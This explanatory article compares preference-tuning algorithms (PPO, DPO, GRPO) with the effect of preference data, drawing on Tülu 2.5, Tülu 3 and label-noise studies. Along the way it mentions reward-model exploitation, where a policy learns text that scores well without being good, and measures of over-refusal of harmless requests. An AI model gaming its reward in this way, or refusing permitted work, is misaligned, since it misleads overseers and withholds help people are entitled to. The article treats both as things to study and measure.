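# Does the preference optimization algorithm matter as much as the preference data?

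## How preference tuning works and what is being compared

Preference tuning is a late stage in training large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. By then the model has trained on a vast amount of text and can continue almost any passage, but its answers are not necessarily polite, truthful or safe. So people, or another model in their place, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better ones. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though several popular algorithms don't use reinforcement learning and much of the feedback no longer comes from humans.

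Developers therefore choose which comparisons to collect and which algorithm to run on them. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, holds that data usually matter more than small differences between algorithms, but also reports that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better than the simpler methods. Both can be true if that advantage is small compared with the gain from better data, which experiments can test. Judging those experiments requires some knowledge of how each algorithm uses a comparison.

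### From a preference pair to a trained model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one chosen (better) and one rejected (worse). For example, suppose the prompt asks whether mixing bleach and vinegar makes a good bathroom cleaner. One response is a yes, with proportions. The other is a warning that the mixture gives off chlorine gas, with advice to use one product at a time and open a window. A labeller picks the warning as the better response.

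Before training on the pairs, most developers run supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses word by word. After SFT, the model answers questions instead of just continuing the text. The rejected response in each pair then gives it an example of what to avoid, which SFT does not provide. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference model, and later training should not move the model too far from it.

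The older route from here goes through a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the score of a response. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links scores to choices. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and y⁺ and y⁻ for the chosen and rejected responses. Then

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

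Equal scores give a 50% chance of either choice, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the pairs:

reward loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

For the bleach question, training raises the warning's score and lowers the cheerful yes's score until the gap matches how often labellers pick the warning. The Bradley–Terry model greatly simplifies human preferences by assuming that they are never circular and that one scale fits every labeller. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out in their survey of the methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, that real preferences violate both assumptions. PPO with a reward model and DPO both rely on Bradley–Terry, so this weakness does little to distinguish them.

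Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) then trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy writes its own answer to the bleach question and the reward model scores it. If the score beats expectations, PPO makes the answer more likely, and otherwise less. A further network, the value model, supplies the expectation, and PPO clips each update so that no single batch moves the policy far. The whole procedure tries to maximize

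average of r(x, y) over the policy's own responses − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and the coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. A reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, so without the penalty the policy will learn to produce odd text that scores well without being good.

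Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model, typically a network about as large as the policy itself. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses (64 in that paper), scores them all, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Four answers to the bleach question with scores of 3, 1, 1 and −1 would get values of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training would then make the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, while the middle two would not push the policy in either direction. GRPO keeps the KL penalty but adds it directly to the loss instead of the reward. DeepSeek also used GRPO for its general assistant, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits the training stage that included it with closer alignment to human preferences. Because that credit covers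 the whole stage, it is little evidence of how GRPO would compare with another algorithm on equal data.

### From the reward to the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that, for any reward function, one can write down the policy that maximizes the objective above.

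π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

In words, take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by Z(x), the sum of those products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every text it could produce. But take logarithms and solve for the reward:

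r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels, and what remains is a set of probabilities that a computer can read straight off the two models. Replace π_opt with the policy in training, put the difference into the reward loss, and the result is the DPO loss:

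DPO loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has already changed the policy. The log-ratio for the warning is +2, so the policy is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the reference model to produce it. The log-ratio for the cheerful yes is −3, so the policy is about a twentieth as likely as the reference model to produce that. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62. The loss, −log 0.62, is therefore about 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when both log-ratios were zero.

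So the odds of the warning relative to the cheerful yes have grown by a factor of e⁵, nearly 150, but the loss has fallen by only a third. With β at 1, the same policy would have a margin of 5 and a loss below 0.01. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from the reference model before the loss flattens out. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same 0.47, even though both answers would have become less likely than under the reference model. Lambert notes that this often happens in practice, with the probability of the rejected response falling further.

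### When PPO and DPO share an optimum

In theory, the two routes solve the same problem if coverage is good, optimization is exact, and the models are flexible enough to express the right answer. Real training violates all three conditions to some degree, and each violation allows the algorithms to produce different results.

Coverage is how fully the responses in the data include those the trained model might produce. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proved that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover every response that any policy might give, whereas online reinforcement learning needs coverage only for policies near the reference model. However, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proved that the two methods reach the same policy whatever the coverage, if the reward model and the policy can express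 the same set of reward functions and optimization is exact. The results are compatible because, when coverage is limited, both methods can reach the same policy without it being the best one.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows how the comparison depends on the flexibility of the models. With unlimited data, a reward model able to express the true reward and a policy able to express the ideal behaviour, both methods reach the optimum. If only the policy is too limited, the reward-model route does at least as well as DPO and sometimes strictly better, since it still finds the best policy within reach. DPO does at least as well when only the reward model is too limited, because it doesn't rely on a separate one. If both are too limited, either method can win. Imbalances between the two models are common. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a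 forerunner of ChatGPT, paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

The same paper tests these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using prompts from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. Reinforcement learning beat a version of DPO that samples fresh responses when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen, but DPO did better when the reward model was deliberately weakened. In runs with 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, a separate reward model increasingly outperformed the reward implicit in a DPO policy as the number of pairs fell. GPT-2 Large is tiny by current standards, so these runs are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size.

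Data and algorithm can also interact. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when the policy cannot express the true reward, DPO finds the closest reward it can express, and which reward counts as closest depends on how often each kind of pair occurs in the dataset. The paper's example has three responses with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable parameter, which can make one of the top two more likely only by making the other less likely. In the bleach question, suppose the warning with advice is worth 3, a bare refusal 2 and the cheerful yes 1. If nearly all the pairs compare the refusal with the cheerful yes, DPO adjusts the parameter to favour refusal, and the best answer becomes less likely than it was before training. The average reward drops below that of the starting model, even with correct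 labels, unlimited data and a starting model that gives all three responses equal probability. According to the paper, the reward-model route can never lower the average in this way. No real model has only one parameter, but the mechanism suggests how a lopsided mixture of pairs could teach refusal under one algorithm and do less harm under another.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that the two methods are equivalent only where the optimal policy prefers the chosen response, and that a bad reference model can prevent this. Suppose the reference model makes the cheerful yes e⁵ times as likely as the warning, the reward gap favors the warning by 0.3, and β is 0.1. The optimum then moves 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 toward the warning on the log scale, which leaves the cheerful yes e² times as likely. They are right that DPO measures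 improvement relative to the reference model, so a falling loss does not guarantee that the chosen response has become the likelier one. Their claim that equivalence holds only under this condition is harder to accept, because the KL-penalized optimum has the same defect, as they acknowledge, and DPO reaches that optimum under the conditions that Shi and colleagues set out. A badly skewed reference model is therefore a reason to worry about both DPO and RLHF.

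### Every loss takes its direction from the label

For DPO, the update on a pair raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight proportional to σ(−margin). In the worked case that weight is σ(−0.5), or 0.38. If a labeller mistakenly marks the cheerful yes as chosen, the margin becomes −0.5, the loss rises to 0.97 and the weight to 0.62. The mislabelled pair then pushes the model in the wrong direction about 1.6 times as hard as the correct pair would have pushed it in the right one, because the weight increases as the margin falls, even when the label is wrong.

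PPO and GRPO don't use preference labels directly, but in preference tuning they rely on a reward model trained on those labels. If enough pairs mistakenly favor cheerful answers about bleach, the reward model gives such answers high scores, and more effective reinforcement learning makes the policy produce more of them. The many direct methods that followed DPO, including IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO, change the loss or drop the reference model, but they also learn which answers to favor from the labels.

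Several groups have flipped labels on purpose to measure how much harm this does. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), preference accuracy, the share of pairs a model ranks correctly, fell from 63.6% to 55.2% under DPO as the share of flipped labels rose from zero to 40%. It fell from 63.5% to 55.3% under cDPO, a variant that allows for label error, and from 66.2% to 58.8% under Dr. DPO, the paper's own method. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered accuracy by seven or eight points for each method, while Dr. DPO led DPO by about three.

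In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), by contrast, a poor choice of loss hurt results on a planning benchmark more than a moderate increase in bad labels did. Raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 30% lowered DPO's win rate against Google's PaLM 2-L from 83.0% to 79.6%, but cDPO trailed DPO by nine or ten points at every noise level.

The kind of labelling error matters as well, because a loss that handles one kind can do worse than plain DPO on another. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports runs in which labels were flipped according to response length, biasing them towards shorter responses. Once a fifth or more of the labels had been flipped, Dr. DPO did worse than plain DPO, while the paper's own method, GAPO, declined gradually.

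Correcting labels helps even when the algorithm stays the same. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the labels that differed from a trained model's predictions, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, and 20% in the summarization dataset TL;DR. DPO on the corrected datasets won 55.7% and 60.2% of comparisons with the SFT model, respectively, more than DPO on the original labels in both cases. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) instead adjusts the loss for a known rate of flipped labels, an adjustment that also works for training reward models. It needs the flip rate, a property of the data, as an input.

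### What counts as data and what as algorithm

Data here means the prompts, the responses, the labels and the mixture (how much of each kind of data the training set contains). Algorithm means the loss, the way of sampling responses, and the regularization that keeps the policy near the reference model. A reward model falls under both, because the pairs it is trained on are data while its size is a design choice.

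Sampling also falls under both data and algorithm, with larger consequences. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses. Online training uses on-policy responses, which the current or a recent version of the model generates during training. DPO is normally offline and PPO is always online, so switching between them changes both the loss and the responses. Researchers disagree on how to classify this difference. *DeepSeekMath* splits every method into a data source, a reward function and an algorithm, and puts online sampling under data source. Raheja and Pochhi treat the choice between online and offline training as a choice of method, perhaps the most consequential one.

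Swamy and colleagues trained models with DPO, keeping every hyperparameter fixed and changing only the training pairs. For the online version, the current policy wrote 25 responses to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom responses became a new pair. The online runs clearly performed better on summarization. One could credit the data, since the loss was the same, or the procedure that made the new pairs, since the reward model had learned from the original comparisons and added no new human judgement. Both descriptions are accurate, so it is safer to treat sampling as a separate factor from the data and the algorithm.

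### How researchers measure the result

The usual measure of helpfulness is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a fixed comparison response. The judge is often another language model, as in the benchmark AlpacaEval. Lambert warns that models such as GPT-4 favour long answers and answers that resemble their own. If such a model also labelled the training pairs, the tuned model can learn its preferences and get a higher win rate from a judge with similar ones.

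Researchers measure toxicity by running a classifier over the model's output and counting what it flags. ToxiGen, for instance, targets hateful text about demographic groups. A safety score is the share of test responses that a judge rates harmless. Testing for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, requires prompts that only look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. XSTest mixes such prompts with unsafe ones. Some evaluations detect refusals by searching for stock phrases, so they miss polite deflections and wrongly count answers that apologize and then comply as refusals.

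Three answers to the bleach question show how far the measures can part company:

| Answer | Toxicity classifier | Safety score | Over-refusal test | Helpfulness judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful yes, with proportions | Passes: no rude word in it | Fails | Passes | May win, if the judge misses the chemistry |
| Warning, with safe advice | Passes | Passes | Passes | Should win |
| Bare refusal | Passes | Passes | Fails | Should lose |

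The toxicity classifier cannot distinguish between these answers, and the most dangerous one passes. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. Averages can also hide the trade-off between toxicity and refusal. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a comparison from the Allen Institute for AI, combines ToxiGen and XSTest into one safety score, so a model could in principle become less toxic and more prone to refuse without changing that score.

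Automatic scoring can also favour one training method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, credits two colleagues in its acknowledgements with pointing out that automatic metrics on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, overstated the gains of the PPO models. Preference accuracy, the measure in some of the label-flipping experiments, is limited in a different way because it records only how a model ranks two ready-made responses, and a model that ranks them well can still write poor responses itself.

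### A fair test

A clean comparison varies one factor, holds the other fixed, and tunes both sides with equal effort. Equal tuning is the easiest of these to neglect. In the original DPO paper, DPO matched or beat PPO on sentiment, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues attribute one of those wins to a weak PPO baseline, whose reward model started from GPT-2 Large and was trained for only three epochs (passes through the data). DPO can be under-tuned too. Swamy and colleagues spent a long time tuning their offline DPO baseline and got scores well above those in earlier papers, which suggests that under-tuning explains part of some published gaps between online and offline training. Using the same β for both algorithms doesn't ensure a fair comparison, because the best value can differ between them.

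It is hard to hold the data fixed when comparing algorithms. Ivison and colleagues gave DPO and PPO the same starting model and the same preference pairs, and cut the larger datasets to 60,908 examples each, but PPO also trained on responses it generated during training. In such a study, "the same data" means the same human or AI judgements.

The opposite design keeps the loss fixed and changes the dataset. Lambert recommends this to students as an exercise, to see whether the results change more than they do between one DPO-like loss and another. The answer depends a lot on which options are compared. If one dataset is good and the other has 40% of its labels flipped, data will seem to be all that matters. The algorithm will seem more important in a study that uses two decent datasets but compares a well-tuned PPO with a carelessly tuned DPO. The most useful comparisons are between datasets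 and algorithms that a competent developer might choose.

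## Fourteen datasets and two algorithms: the Tülu 2.5 experiments

People who argue that preference data matter more than the algorithm usually cite Ivison and colleagues, whose experiments at the Allen Institute for AI produced a family of models called Tülu 2.5. They tested one algorithm on fourteen datasets and two algorithms on five. They then ranked four ingredients of preference tuning by how much each can improve a model. These were, in order, the quality of the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model, and the prompts for PPO training. The overall scores support ranking data above the algorithm, but the gap is smaller than the headline figures suggest. On safety, nearly the whole result comes from a single source of data.

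### The design

The main runs started from Tülu 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 that had already gone through SFT. Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train one model on each of the fourteen datasets. The labels came from votes on web forums in two datasets, from human labellers or users in six, and from language models, mostly GPT-4, in the other six. The smallest dataset had about 7,000 pairs and the largest had 500,000, so this first comparison does not separate the effect of a dataset's quality from that of its size.

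For the second comparison they picked five datasets, cut the larger ones to 60,908 pairs, and trained with both DPO and PPO:

- StackExchange, where the chosen answer is the one that got more votes on a question-and-answer site.
- Chatbot Arena (2023), where users of a public website put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. It has only about 20,000 pairs.
- HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers compared replies for helpfulness and harmlessness.
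- Nectar, in which GPT-4 ranked replies from several models.
- UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored replies from several models separately for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The version here averages the four scores.

Eleven benchmarks measured the results in six categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The safety score combines ToxiGen and XSTest. The overall average weights the categories equally, so a model that loses 12 points on safety loses 2 points overall.

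| Training | Average | Safety | Truthfulness | Coding | Reasoning | Instructions | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 56.8 | 91.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 | 47.8 | 44.2 | 55.4 |
| StackExchange, DPO | 56.7 | 92.0 | 56.2 | 42.4 | 47.8 | 46.7 | 55.3 |
| StackExchange, PPO | 57.3 | 92.6 | 54.2 | 46.4 | 47.8 | 47.4 | 55.1 |
| Chatbot Arena, DPO | 54.7 | 67.3 | 58.5 | 45.9 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 55.4 |
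| Chatbot Arena, PPO | 55.9 | 79.4 | 55.8 | 46.4 | 49.2 | 49.7 | 55.2 |
| HH-RLHF, DPO | 57.8 | 93.4 | 60.0 | 44.2 | 47.6 | 46.6 | 55.2 |
| HH-RLHF, PPO | 57.9 | 92.8 | 58.0 | 45.9 | 48.6 | 47.0 | 54.9 |
| Nectar, DPO | 58.4 | 93.3 | 68.1 | 39.0 | 45.8 | 48.4 | 55.6 |
| Nectar, PPO | 58.7 | 92.6 | 60.1 | 45.6 | 51.2 | 47.4 | 55.2 |
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 61.0 | 91.9 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 50.9 | 52.8 | 55.3 |
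| UltraFeedback, PPO | 62.2 | 91.8 | 71.5 | 47.7 | 52.0 | 54.4 | 56.0 |

### The overall average

Training on the best of the five datasets instead of the worst raises the average score by 6.3 points under both DPO and PPO. PPO beats DPO on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average. Its lead ranges from 0.1 points on HH-RLHF to 1.2 on Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback. If the two algorithms were equally good and each comparison were a coin toss, PPO would win all five one time in 32, so its lead is probably real.

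The choice of data also determines whether preference tuning is worth doing at all. After DPO on StackExchange votes, the model scores 0.1 points lower than it did after SFT, and training on Chatbot Arena votes lowers the average under both algorithms. UltraFeedback adds 4.2 points with DPO and 5.4 with PPO. The five datasets rank in the same order under both algorithms, so a developer with limited computing power could choose the data using DPO, which needs less of it than PPO, and have some confidence that the choice would also be right for PPO.

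Lambert, a co-author of the study, presented its results as a series of steps in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*. DPO on HH-RLHF adds 1.3 points to the SFT model, switching to UltraFeedback adds another 2.9, and switching from DPO to PPO adds 1.2. The first step uses all of HH-RLHF, which is more than twice the size of UltraFeedback. With the sizes matched, the first two gains become 1.0 and 3.2, which slightly strengthens the case for better data.

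The same post also concludes more broadly that variants of the algorithm normally differ less than popular datasets do. At the time, one widely used training library already offered seven loss functions for DPO alone. The conclusion may be right, but these experiments are weak evidence for it because they included only one direct method.

The choice of algorithm can also affect individual skills much more than the average score. On Nectar, PPO's average lead was only 0.3 points, but it was 6.6 points better at coding, 5.4 better at reasoning, and 8.0 worse on truthfulness. The choice would therefore matter a lot to a developer building a coding assistant on Nectar. PPO was also better at coding on the other four datasets, by 0.5 to 4.0 points, and worse on truthfulness on every dataset except UltraFeedback.

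### One dataset accounts for the safety result

Tülu 2 13B had a safety score of 91.8 before preference tuning. DPO on the 2023 Chatbot Arena votes cut it to 67.3, and DPO on a newer set of votes from 2024 cut it to 58.1. No other change in the experiments was nearly as large. With PPO on the 2023 votes, the score fell to 79.4, so PPO avoided about half of the drop. The 2024 votes were not among the five datasets in the PPO comparison.

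On the other four datasets, the two algorithms' safety scores never differ by more than 0.7 points, and DPO is ahead on three of them. PPO's average advantage of 2.3 points across all five datasets therefore comes entirely from Chatbot Arena. Without it, PPO is 0.2 points behind. The choice among the remaining four datasets also makes little difference to safety, with scores ranging from 91.9 to 93.4 under DPO and from 91.8 to 92.8 under PPO.

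Chatbot Arena votes probably have this effect because the person who asks the question also casts the vote. A user who wants help with something harmful, or is just testing what the models will do, has little reason to vote for a refusal. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF, by contrast, had instructions to compare some replies for harmlessness. The amount of data can't explain the effect, since Chatbot Arena had only a third as many pairs as the other four datasets.

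Chatbot Arena ranks last under DPO because of its safety score. On the average of the other five categories, it ranks second under DPO, with 52.2 against 54.8 for UltraFeedback, and third under PPO. Its votes improved reasoning and instruction following more than HH-RLHF did under both algorithms. A developer might reasonably mix them with other pairs that preserve refusals, but each experiment used only one dataset, so the results don't show how such a mixture would perform.

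PPO's smaller drop in safety is harder to interpret. PPO may have a real advantage on data of this kind, for example because it trains on the model's own responses, or it may simply have moved the model less. The rest of the Chatbot Arena results fit the second explanation. DPO raised reasoning by 2.4 points over the SFT model and instruction following by 6.6, while PPO raised them by 1.4 and 5.5. DPO also gained 1.9 points on truthfulness, where PPO lost 0.8. So the PPO model learned less from the votes, both good and bad, apart from a slightly better result in coding. A DPO run with a larger β would also have stayed closer to the SFT model, and it might have kept as much safety. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the algorithms at equal KL divergence from the reference model.

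PPO's lead over DPO on the Chatbot Arena data comes entirely from safety. PPO scored 12.1 points higher in that category, which adds 2.0 points to its overall average, but its lead in that average is only 1.2 points. Across the other five categories combined, PPO did worse than DPO.

The combined score also doesn't show whether the fall from 91.8 to 67.3 reflects more hateful text, more compliance with dangerous requests, or both. These problems need different remedies, since filtering hateful replies out of the chosen responses might reduce hateful text without reducing compliance with dangerous requests.

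### How far the ranking depends on the menu

The usual argument that data matters more compares a 6.3-point spread across datasets with a gap of about one point between algorithms. This comparison isn't quite fair, because a spread grows with the number of options. Two values drawn at random from a bell curve differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average. The average gap between the highest and lowest values is 2.3 standard deviations for five draws and 3.4 for fourteen. So even if datasets and algorithms varied equally, five datasets would show about twice the spread of two algorithms, and fourteen about three times.

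The average difference between two datasets is a better measure than the raw spread. Across all ten pairs, it is 2.9 points under DPO and 2.8 under PPO, compared with 0.7 between the algorithms. By this measure, the choice of data matters about four times as much as the choice of algorithm, whereas the raw spread gave a ratio of nine.

The spread also depends on which datasets are compared. Without Chatbot Arena, it shrinks from 6.3 points to 4.3 under DPO and 4.9 under PPO. Removing UltraFeedback as well leaves three ordinary datasets, with a spread of 1.7 under DPO and 1.4 under PPO. PPO's mean lead over DPO on those three is 0.3 points. The choice of dataset still matters more than the choice of algorithm, but both effects are now so small that a careless choice of β could outweigh either.

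Averaging across categories also exaggerates the importance of data relative to the algorithm, because gains in some categories cancel losses in others. Within individual categories, PPO and DPO differ by 2.0 points on average, regardless of which scores higher. Two datasets differ by an average of 4.6 points under DPO and 3.4 under PPO. By this measure, data matter about twice as much as the algorithm, and Chatbot Arena's effect on safety accounts for a good part of that.

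The ranking holds in every one of these checks for the datasets and algorithms in the study, but the ratio ranges from nine down to about two, so no single figure in that range measures the relative importance of data. The comparison was also uneven, because Ivison and colleagues used datasets that ranged from excellent to harmful but only two algorithms, both established and with working implementations. Including a third, worse algorithm would have widened the gap between algorithms.

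### A second base model and a contradictory sentence

Ivison and colleagues also tried both algorithms on Llama 3 8B, a newer and stronger base model, using UltraFeedback data. In their results table, PPO raises the SFT model's average score from 61.3 to 64.9, or to 65.8 with a much larger reward model, while DPO raises it to 64.1. They write that the outcome was similar to that of the other experiments, with "DPO performing better than PPO", but this is almost certainly a slip, because the category scores in the table are consistent with the averages and PPO also did better in the other experiments.

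With the smaller reward model, however, PPO's whole lead comes from instruction following, where it scores 56.0 to DPO's 50.4. DPO is 0.2 points ahead on average over the other five categories. Part of the instruction-following score comes from AlpacaEval, whose judge tends to score long answers higher. Interconnects describes the Tülu 2.5 PPO models as "extremely yappy" despite their high scores on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length. Some of PPO's advantage may therefore come from the judge's biases.

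The run also reused the settings that had worked for Llama 2, without a new search. According to Interconnects, early attempts to use PPO on other base models had gone less well than the work on Llama 2. The post also relays private reports from people in the field that PPO can beat DPO by well over 5% on average, but notes that these reports omit which evaluations were used. The published results show a gap that large in single categories but not in the overall average, so the reports need not be false.

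### Tülu 3 compares more algorithms

When the Allen Institute built its next family, Tülu 3, on Llama 3.1 later in 2024, the team repeated the exercise with more algorithms. They held the data fixed at UltraFeedback and compared DPO, PPO, SimPO and a length-normalized version of DPO. In ordinary DPO, the log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), so a long response can build up a large log-ratio from many small changes. The length-normalized version divides by the number of tokens, written |y|:

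length-normalized loss = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − (β/|y⁻|) · log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

Ordinary DPO and the better of two PPO runs finished within half a point of each other, and neither improved on the SFT model. The best length-normalized run finished about two points above ordinary DPO and PPO, and SimPO finished two to four points below them. With four algorithms instead of two, the gap between best and worst grew to more than four points, close to the spread across datasets in Tülu 2.5 excluding Chatbot Arena.

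That probably doesn't put algorithms level with data, because the settings mattered even more than the algorithms. Length-normalized DPO with too small a β scored about ten points lower than the same algorithm with a good one. The team also tried six settings for length-normalized DPO, the most of any algorithm, and only two for SimPO, which gave length-normalized DPO a better chance of a high score. PPO and DPO, the pair that researchers argue about most, were nearly tied on this dataset, although PPO used more than ten times as much computing. The team chose length-normalized DPO for the preference stage of the released models.

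The Tülu 3 team also ran the opposite test, keeping DPO as the algorithm and changing how they built the data. Adding distinct prompts improved the results much more than adding pairs for the same prompts. Prompts not used in SFT worked slightly better than reused ones. Including responses from the model being trained also helped. The choice of language model for labelling made little difference, with GPT-4o and several alternatives all within about a point of each other.

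None of these changes had as large an effect as replacing Chatbot Arena with UltraFeedback did in the earlier study. The Tülu 3 options were all sensible, and among sensible options, changing the data and changing the algorithm each tend to make a difference of a point or two.

### The same votes do different damage to different models

Each comparison above changed the data but kept the starting model fixed, so it can't show how much of the Chatbot Arena loss was due to the model. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) varied the starting model instead. They took OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute, early in pretraining, after 49 billion tokens of text. They then made six versions by training each on 500 million more tokens of a different kind of text, about 1% of the earlier amount. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on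 safety text consisting of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts.

All six versions then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and the same DPO. After SFT, the web version refused 89.5% of harmful prompts and the safety version 88.2%, averaged over three benchmarks, so the safety text had made no useful difference on this test.

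The difference appeared after DPO on about 20,000 Chatbot Arena votes. The web version lost 9.1 points of refusal and the safety version lost 6.8. The 2.3-point gap is small but steady, with a standard deviation of 0.4 across three repeats. With 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, the losses were 32.2 and 24.0 points. In both cases, the late safety text prevented about a quarter of the web version's loss.

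These figures differ from the results in Tülu 2.5, where UltraFeedback left safety unchanged and Chatbot Arena lowered it. In the small model, UltraFeedback lowered safety more than three times as much as Chatbot Arena did. Part of that gap comes from longer training, since the UltraFeedback run took 469 update steps and the Chatbot Arena run about 160. Safety fell by similar amounts per step, roughly 0.07 points with UltraFeedback and 0.06 with Chatbot Arena.

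The amount of pretraining also seems to matter. Lu and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback experiment from a checkpoint pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens, and the web version still refused about 85% of harmful prompts after DPO, compared with 57% for the early-checkpoint version. Llama 2 was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, which may be why UltraFeedback did not harm it. The measures also differ, because the Tülu safety score captures changes in toxicity that a count of refusals would miss.

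Models can also become less likely to refuse without training on any preference data. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to train the web and safety versions to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, rewarding only correct answers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web version and 6.1 in the safety version. Neither the arithmetic task nor UltraFeedback's helpfulness scores reward refusal, so further training on either can weaken it as a side effect. The DPO and GRPO runs had different data and goals, so they can't be used to rank the two algorithms, but the result suggests that bad votes aren't the only risk.

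The timing of the safety text mattered. The model trained on safety text and then filtered web text later lost an average of 36 points of refusal under UltraFeedback DPO, compared with 21 when the order was reversed. The safety version also had drawbacks. It retained more of its refusals of harmless prompts that only look dangerous, and it scored 0.9 points lower on general capability. A harmful-content classifier showed at most a weak difference between the two versions' answers, so the extra refusals did not clearly make the output safer.

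Late safety text probably explains little of what happened to Tülu 2 13B. As pretraining grew longer and the 500 million tokens of late text became a smaller share of it, the protection under UltraFeedback shrank from 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens to 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. Keeping the share at 1% of 4 trillion would take about 40 billion tokens of late text, and Lu and colleagues did not test that much. They also tested the Chatbot Arena votes only on the early checkpoint. Until someone tests those votes on a fully pretrained model with different late text, the 24.5 points that Tülu 2 lost are best read as the effect of the votes on that particular model.

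## PPO and DPO on the same human preference data: toxicity, bias and truthfulness

The Tülu experiments combined hateful text and refusals in one safety score, so they can't show which of the two a training run changed. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) measured five outcomes separately in the base model, after SFT, and after PPO or DPO. PPO and DPO gave much the same results, several of which were bad.

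### Five outcomes at three stages

Li and colleagues used four base models, Meta's Llama-7B and three models from Pythia, a family of open research models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first used SFT to train each model to imitate the chosen responses in about 100,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. They then trained one copy of each model with DPO and another with PPO. They trained the reward model for PPO on the same pairs, so both algorithms relied on the same human judgements.

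| Outcome | Test | Net result | Where the change happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Worst of five continuations of a provocative sentence opening | Almost no change | Slight rise in SFT, slight fall in PPO or DPO |
| Stereotypes | Share of 1,152 biased statements the model agrees with | From under 0.4 to over 0.8 | Mostly SFT |
| Truthfulness | Multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA's 817 questions | Down 25% on average | Mostly SFT |
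| Missed moral wrongs | Share of 983 wrong actions the model does not call wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | SFT, then PPO or DPO |
| Privacy leakage | How often the model gives out details marked as private, over 1,800 prompts | Up 12% on average | Mostly PPO or DPO |

The 25% and 12% figures are averages over all four models and both algorithms. They are probably relative changes, because the paper describes a drop of about 17.5 percentage points in missed moral wrongs as a 31% improvement.

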